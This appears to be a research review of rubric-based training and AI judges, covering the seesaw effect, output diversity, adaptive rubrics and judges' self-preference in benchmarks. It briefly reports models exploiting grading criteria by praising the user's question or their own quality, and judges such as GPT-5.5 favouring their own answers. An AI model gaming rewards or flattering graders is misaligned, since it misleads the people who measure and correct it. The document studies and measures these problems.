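Huang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that strict criteria can harm more open-ended abilities. They built a bank of over 10,000 rubrics and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples. Some criteria were strict constraints that software could check. For others, a judge scored qualities such as empathy, insight and style.

When the researchers trained only on creativity and empathy, scores fell by 6.0 points on Collie and 5.9 on IFEval, which both test whether a model follows exact instructions. When they trained only on instruction-following, the score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, fell by 2.2 points. They call this the "seesaw effect" and say that strict training reduces creativity, though the decline they cite is in emotional intelligence and is much smaller than the losses on Collie and IFEval.

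The researchers then trained in stages, with strict instructions first and creative and social tasks afterwards. Most scores rose:

| Benchmark | Before training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing V3 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| WritingBench | 75.7 | 80.1 |
| EQ-Bench3 | 73.4 | 79.6 |
| Collie | 35.8 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 83.6 | 81.7 |

Both one-sided models trained on rubrics, so the seesaw seems to come from training on one kind of criterion at a time. Huang and colleagues present the staged schedule as a practical measure and don't claim it fully solves the problem.

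A strict rule can make writing less formulaic by forbidding a particular habit, and one such rule even helped with the creative tasks. In early runs, the model learned to exploit particular criteria, so the researchers scored any answer that praised the user's question or its own quality as zero. This made training more stable and allowed longer runs.

### Do answers become more alike?

Higher writing scores don't show that answers remain varied, because a model could write the same excellent story every time. Critics of school rubrics similarly feared that students would all learn one formula.

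Much of the sameness in AI writing comes from earlier stages of training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured how much features such as the setting varied in stories that models wrote from the opening "Once upon a time". Models trained to follow instructions wrote far less varied stories than their base models. Larger instruction-trained models usually showed less variety than smaller ones.

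*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, through the stages of post-training. Sixteen answers to the same prompt initially contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers, but only 1.8 by the end. On story prompts, the Think version's wording became more varied while its meanings became more alike, so counting different words would have missed the loss of variety in meaning. Reinforcement learning increased the variety of meaning in the Think version on most tasks. In the Instruct version, it removed 37% of the base model's variety on a set of mathematics problems, where the reward came from automatic checks. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce variety without a rubric, and anyone comparing a rubric-trained model with a base model would wrongly attribute losses from earlier stages to the rubric.

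Hou and colleagues avoided the first problem by comparing their trained models with the instruction-trained Qwen3-4B they started from. Each model wrote six answers to each of 32 creative prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acting as the judge, compared two models' sets at a time and rated the difference in variety from −3 to +3, where 1 means slightly more varied. The researchers converted the average margin into a score:

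variety score = ½ + average margin ÷ 6

RISE-RL scored 5.8% higher than the original model. If the original model scored 0.50, RISE-RL scored 0.529, which corresponds to an average margin of about 0.17. This gain is small, roughly a sixth of the smallest difference the judge could report in a single comparison.

The judge also assessed only expression, including sentence structure, viewpoint, tone and imagery, and was instructed not to expect different plots or themes. Six stories with the same twist could therefore count as varied if their narrators sounded different. No human readers took part in the comparison. And because RISE-RL adds guidance that pushes the model to explore, its result doesn't isolate the effect of a rubric reward on variety.

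### Criteria written for each request

Many developers have moved from fixed rubrics to adaptive ones. In their survey, Chen and colleagues attribute this change partly to evidence that fixed rubrics approximate complex rewards poorly. For writing tasks, developers hope adaptive rubrics will let graders judge a eulogy and a grant application by different criteria.

In *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a separate rubric for each request. It proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for that request, merges them into five to eight, and describes what each level of performance looks like. During training, the rubric stays the same for every answer to a given request. The writing model sees the rubric before it starts writing, both in training and in use. The descriptions separate requirements from optional matters of style, which should leave room for different arguments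 and structures.

The study trained Qwen3-4B in several ways and scored the results on WritingBench:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Imitating good answers, no rubric | 0.725 |
| Imitation, with rubrics written in one step | 0.719 |
| Imitation, with rubrics built in several steps | 0.816 |
| One-step rubrics, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 |
| Several-step rubrics, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 |

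Adding a rubric to imitation training helped only when the rubric was carefully built. The carefully built rubrics and the others were all specific to the request, so the experiment does not compare adaptive criteria with rigid ones. *Health-SCORE* comes closer to that comparison. Training on its fixed-axis baseline produced answers 65% longer than training on its own rubrics. This result covers only length, and the difference may reflect the content of the criteria as much as their flexibility.

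Writer-R1's answers got longer on average, but not in every type of task. On HelloBench, a test of long-form writing, the average rose from 1,627 to 1,998 words for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 1,561 to 1,835 for the 8-billion one. Most of the increase came from text completion, where the smaller model's average rose from 1,993 to 3,756 words. Both models wrote less in dialogue. The overall increase is much smaller than the fourfold one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, perhaps because a model with access to the rubric doesn't need to add material on the chance that it earns points.

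Writer-R1's gains have support from human graders, which most of the evidence on these questions lacks. Four experts graded anonymous answers, and the average score they gave rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one. But they used the same criteria and scale as the AI judges, and they graded the answers for quality. Their scores don't measure how alike a model's answers are, such as whether its eulogies would all open with the same memory.

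## Rubric grading in published benchmarks and training pipelines

AI judges in published benchmarks often come from a model family that is also on the leaderboard. Most of these benchmarks compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, but few use the comparison to test whether the judge favours its own family.

### OpenAI models grading OpenAI models

According to *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026), physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation in OpenAI's HealthBench. The judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) also used in its early experiments. Pombal and colleagues found that Gemma 4B overestimated its own HealthBench score by nearly 11 points, but they didn't test GPT-4.1, so the bias in the official scores is unknown.

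Dhole tested whether such specific criteria help a judge. Qwen models chose between a physician's reply and a bad one, which another Qwen model had written to satisfy criteria from unrelated questions. The judges picked the physician's reply more often when they had the question's own criteria than when they had general criteria or none. With general criteria, both replies often passed. The bad replies were probably off topic, though, so the result is weak evidence of how well specific criteria help a judge choose between two competent answers.

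*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The researchers spent weeks on each rubric, working with an author of the paper being replicated, and the rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in total. OpenAI's o3-mini grades a replication for about $66, a job that takes a human expert tens of hours. Measured against expert grades on partial replications of five papers, its F1 score was 0.83. F1 combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of deserved passes it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The replications in this test were built from scratch or adapted from the original authors' code, so the result doesn't show how o3-mini grades work by OpenAI's agents.

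The main text of *PaperBench* reports no test of self-preference. In the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 21.0%, ahead of OpenAI's o1 with 13.2%. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, gave its own replications only 2.6%. Any favouritism towards OpenAI models was therefore too weak to put one of them first, but it could have narrowed the gap.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Its main results rely on human experts, who see the work without labels and spend over an hour on each comparison. OpenAI also offers an automated pairwise grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 70.8%.

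The automated grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with self-preference. But agreement would also be lower if the grader were too harsh on OpenAI's models, and it was lower for strong models in general because their work is harder to tell from a professional's. Subtracting the experts' average score for each model from the grader's would show whether the grader was too generous to OpenAI's models.

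### From a panel to a single judge

Mercor used three judges for its first productivity benchmark. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)*, Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) had 76 professionals write 200 tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine, with 5,818 criteria. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 voted on each criterion. All three were also on the leaderboard, so the researchers compared each judge's score for its own answers with the other two judges' average:

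| Judge | Own answers, own score | Own answers, others' average | Gap | Judge's usual gap across all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.8 | 56.8 | −6.0 | −5.6 |
| o3 | 59.9 | 60.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 58.1 | +5.4 | +6.1 |

Gemini's apparent bias towards its own answers disappears after adjusting for its general leniency. With the usual gap in leniency subtracted, the three judges marked their own answers down by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7 points. This is good evidence against a large self-preference in these judges, although the comparison would miss any favour that all three show towards the same answers.

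The panel agreed with human experts on 89% of criteria, only slightly more than the best single judge (88.4%). If three judges each made independent errors on about 12% of criteria, a majority vote would be right about 96% of the time. The panel's agreement was well below that, so the judges probably made many of the same mistakes. Errors in the human grades, which nobody reviewed, would also lower the measured agreement. The experts graded only Gemini's answers, so we can't tell from their grades whether the panel grades other models' answers differently.

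For APEX-Agents, published in January 2026, Mercor switched to a single judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which also ranked first on the leaderboard with a score of 24.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 23.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The judge matched expert verdicts on 98.5% of 747 graded criteria.

Mercor's check for self-preference is much weaker. It covers 84 verdicts on Gemini's own work, including one undeserved pass. Mercor calls this a false positive rate of 1.2%, in line with the rate for other models. But a false positive rate should be calculated only over the criteria that the work failed. If Gemini failed at the same rate as the whole sample, it failed about 60 criteria, and one error in 60 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 9%. Mercor also argues that hiding the agent's intermediate steps reduces the risk, but the judge still sees the final work, which may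 be enough for it to prefer its own style.

An agent must meet every criterion to pass a task, so wrongly passing it on a single criterion can decide the result. Suppose a quarter of Gemini's attempts miss exactly one criterion, and the judge wrongly passes 5% of those misses instead of 1%. Gemini's score would then rise by 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, or one percentage point, which equals its lead over GPT-5.2.

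### What ProfBench's bias figures measure

*ProfBench* covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Its 38 annotators, most with advanced degrees and work experience, wrote the criteria without AI help. They also graded reports by OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, producing 7,347 verdicts. When other experts regraded 1,127 of these, agreement corrected for chance was 0.912. Experts on GDPval agreed much less, perhaps because they chose between whole pieces of work. Narrow criteria may therefore give researchers a more reliable standard for checking AI judges.

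Wang and colleagues used the expert verdicts to test more than 40 judge configurations. For each of the three report writers, they subtracted the share of criteria the experts passed from the share the judge passed. The bias index is the largest of the three differences minus the smallest:

| Judge | o3's reports | DeepSeek R1's reports | Grok 4's reports | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | +3.0 | +0.8 | +1.5 | 2.2 |
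| DeepSeek R1 | −11.6 | −9.3 | −8.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | +2.3 | +2.5 | +2.2 | 0.3 |

The index measures any uneven treatment. GPT-4.1 nano has the highest index here because it graded o3, a model from its own company, especially harshly.

Self-preference can still be calculated for the three judges that graded their own reports, using the double difference that Lin applied to exam answers. For o3 and DeepSeek R1, it is

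(3.0 − 0.8) + (−9.3 + 11.6) = 2.2 + 2.3 = 4.5

Each judge therefore favoured itself over the other by about 2.3 points on average. The same calculation gives 1.3 points for o3 and Grok 4, and −0.6 for Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1. Across the three pairs, judges favoured their own reports by an average of about one point, measured against human experts.

Most of the judges in the table can't be told apart from an unbiased one. The tests used half the verdicts, or about 1,200 per report writer. If a judge disagrees with the experts on a fifth of them, each difference in the table has a standard error of about 1.3 points. With independent errors, even an unbiased judge would then have an average index of about 2.2.

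Wang and colleagues also found that more reasoning often increased the index. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the index rose from 0.6 at low reasoning effort to 3.0 at high effort. The judge's generosity rose by 2.6 points for reports by o3, 1.8 for Grok 4's and only 0.2 for DeepSeek R1's. A preference for models from the same developer could explain part of this, since o3 is also an OpenAI model, but it doesn't explain the rise for Grok 4.

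The official judge is GPT-OSS-120B, with high reasoning effort for physics, chemistry and style and low effort for everything else. This combination had an index of 0.5, but it was selected using the same verdicts that produced that figure, so it may do worse on new reports. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 took the top two places on the leaderboard. The expert grades support the judge's treatment of o3 but include no reports by GPT-5.

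Wang and colleagues criticise another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both its criteria and its reference answers. Gemini then scored above 48.5 out of 50 on all four scales, by far the best result. A rubric that favours the answers of the model that wrote it could explain this, but without expert criteria for the same tasks, nobody can tell how much of the lead came from better answers.

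### Cheap judges in training

Cost limits the choice of judge even more in training. Grading sixteen answers to each of 5,000 prompts on ten criteria takes 800,000 verdicts. At the prices in *ProfBench*, that would cost roughly $150 with GPT-OSS-120B and over $9,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers therefore have a strong reason to use small judges, even though models learned to exploit some small judges in the training experiments. Some developers use the model being trained as its own judge, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.

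A benchmark's scoring rule may also change when its rubrics are used for training. The APEX-Agents leaderboard gives no credit for partly finished tasks, so meeting easy criteria can't make up for an important failure. Mercor suggests that the percentage of criteria met can be more informative in training because it rewards partial progress. But scoring by percentage also brings back the incentive to collect points from easy criteria.

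### Medical judges in 2026

OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarking, according to a 2026 review by Li and colleagues that Ansari and colleagues cite. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) counted GPT judges in 36 of 49 studies, and 27 of those used only GPT judges. It warns that a GPT judge may miss the errors a GPT model makes. A larger review of 134 studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found that AI judges agreed moderately to strongly with experts in many settings, but that agreement varied widely between tasks, rubrics and judges.

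A model's answers may deserve the high score its own judge gives them, so the score isn't proof of bias. For medical advice, only human experts can determine whether the answers deserve it, and Ansari and colleagues haven't finished their physician review.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and AI judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared the same pairs of unlabelled answers. The AI judges generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 showed strong self-preference, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. Its rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of −0.200 with the specialists', which means that about 60% of pairs of systems were in the opposite order if there were no ties. With only a few systems to rank, a few reversals can produce that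 figure. Still, GPT-5.5's preference for its own answers is hard to defend as better medical judgment, because specialists saw the same answers and disagreed.

Some newer work uses judges from several model families alongside human grades. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compares physicians' scores with those of eight single judges and a panel that averages the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.

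### How much protection the safeguards offer

The simplest safeguard against self-preference is to use a judge from a different model family, but no such judge is available for a leaderboard that includes every major developer. Each model's scores could instead exclude judges from its own family, but differences in the remaining judges' strictness would then distort the ranking. In the first APEX benchmark, the average of all three judges' scores was 59.9 for Gemini and 54.8 for Sonnet. Excluding each model's score for itself changes the averages to 58.1 and 56.8. The gap shrinks from 5.1 points to 1.3, even though neither judge favoured itself, because the exclusion removes Gemini's most lenient judge and Sonnet's strictest. Benchmark developers should adjust for strictness before leaving any judge out.

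Panels became popular partly through work by Verga and colleagues in 2024, which *Autorubric* cites as evidence that a mix of models can outperform a single judge in some settings. A panel's accuracy also depends on how it combines votes. Suppose a judge grading its own output passes 40% of the criteria that the output fails, two outside judges each pass 10% of them, and the judges' errors are independent. The panel then passes 51% of the failed criteria if one vote is enough, 8% if it requires a majority, and 0.4% if it requires unanimity. But requiring unanimity also rejects more good work, and none of these rules corrects an error that all the judges share.

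Many of these benchmarks write the correct answer into the criterion, which then partly serves as a reference answer. One APEX rubric requires a legal memo to conclude that certain albums "are not works made for hire". The judge can check for that conclusion without knowing copyright law, much as Lin's judges could check exam answers against the official ones. Mercor also wrote a model answer for every APEX-Agents task, and the judge passed all of them, which shows that it can recognise correct work but not that it catches failures.

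Human spot checks can detect favouritism only if they include enough criteria that the judge's own responses failed. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of the criteria that other models fail, but 5% of those it fails itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers need about 280 failed criteria from the judge's own responses and as many from other models' responses. Mercor had about 60 from its judge's responses. Deliberately selecting failed criteria, instead of sampling from all criteria, would reduce the number that humans need to check.

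Dropping criteria on which judges disagree removes many doubtful verdicts, but it can also change what a benchmark measures. In one *Autorubric* test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. Dropping every disputed criterion would remove almost twice as large a share of the critical-analysis criteria as of the other two kinds, so the benchmark would reward analysis less.

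Judges can also agree because they overlook the same fault. In another *Autorubric* test, on 100 chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash identified 70% of the replies labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. If other judges miss overlong replies as often, their grades for length will agree, and the criterion will stay in the rubric even though it fails to penalise most overlong replies.
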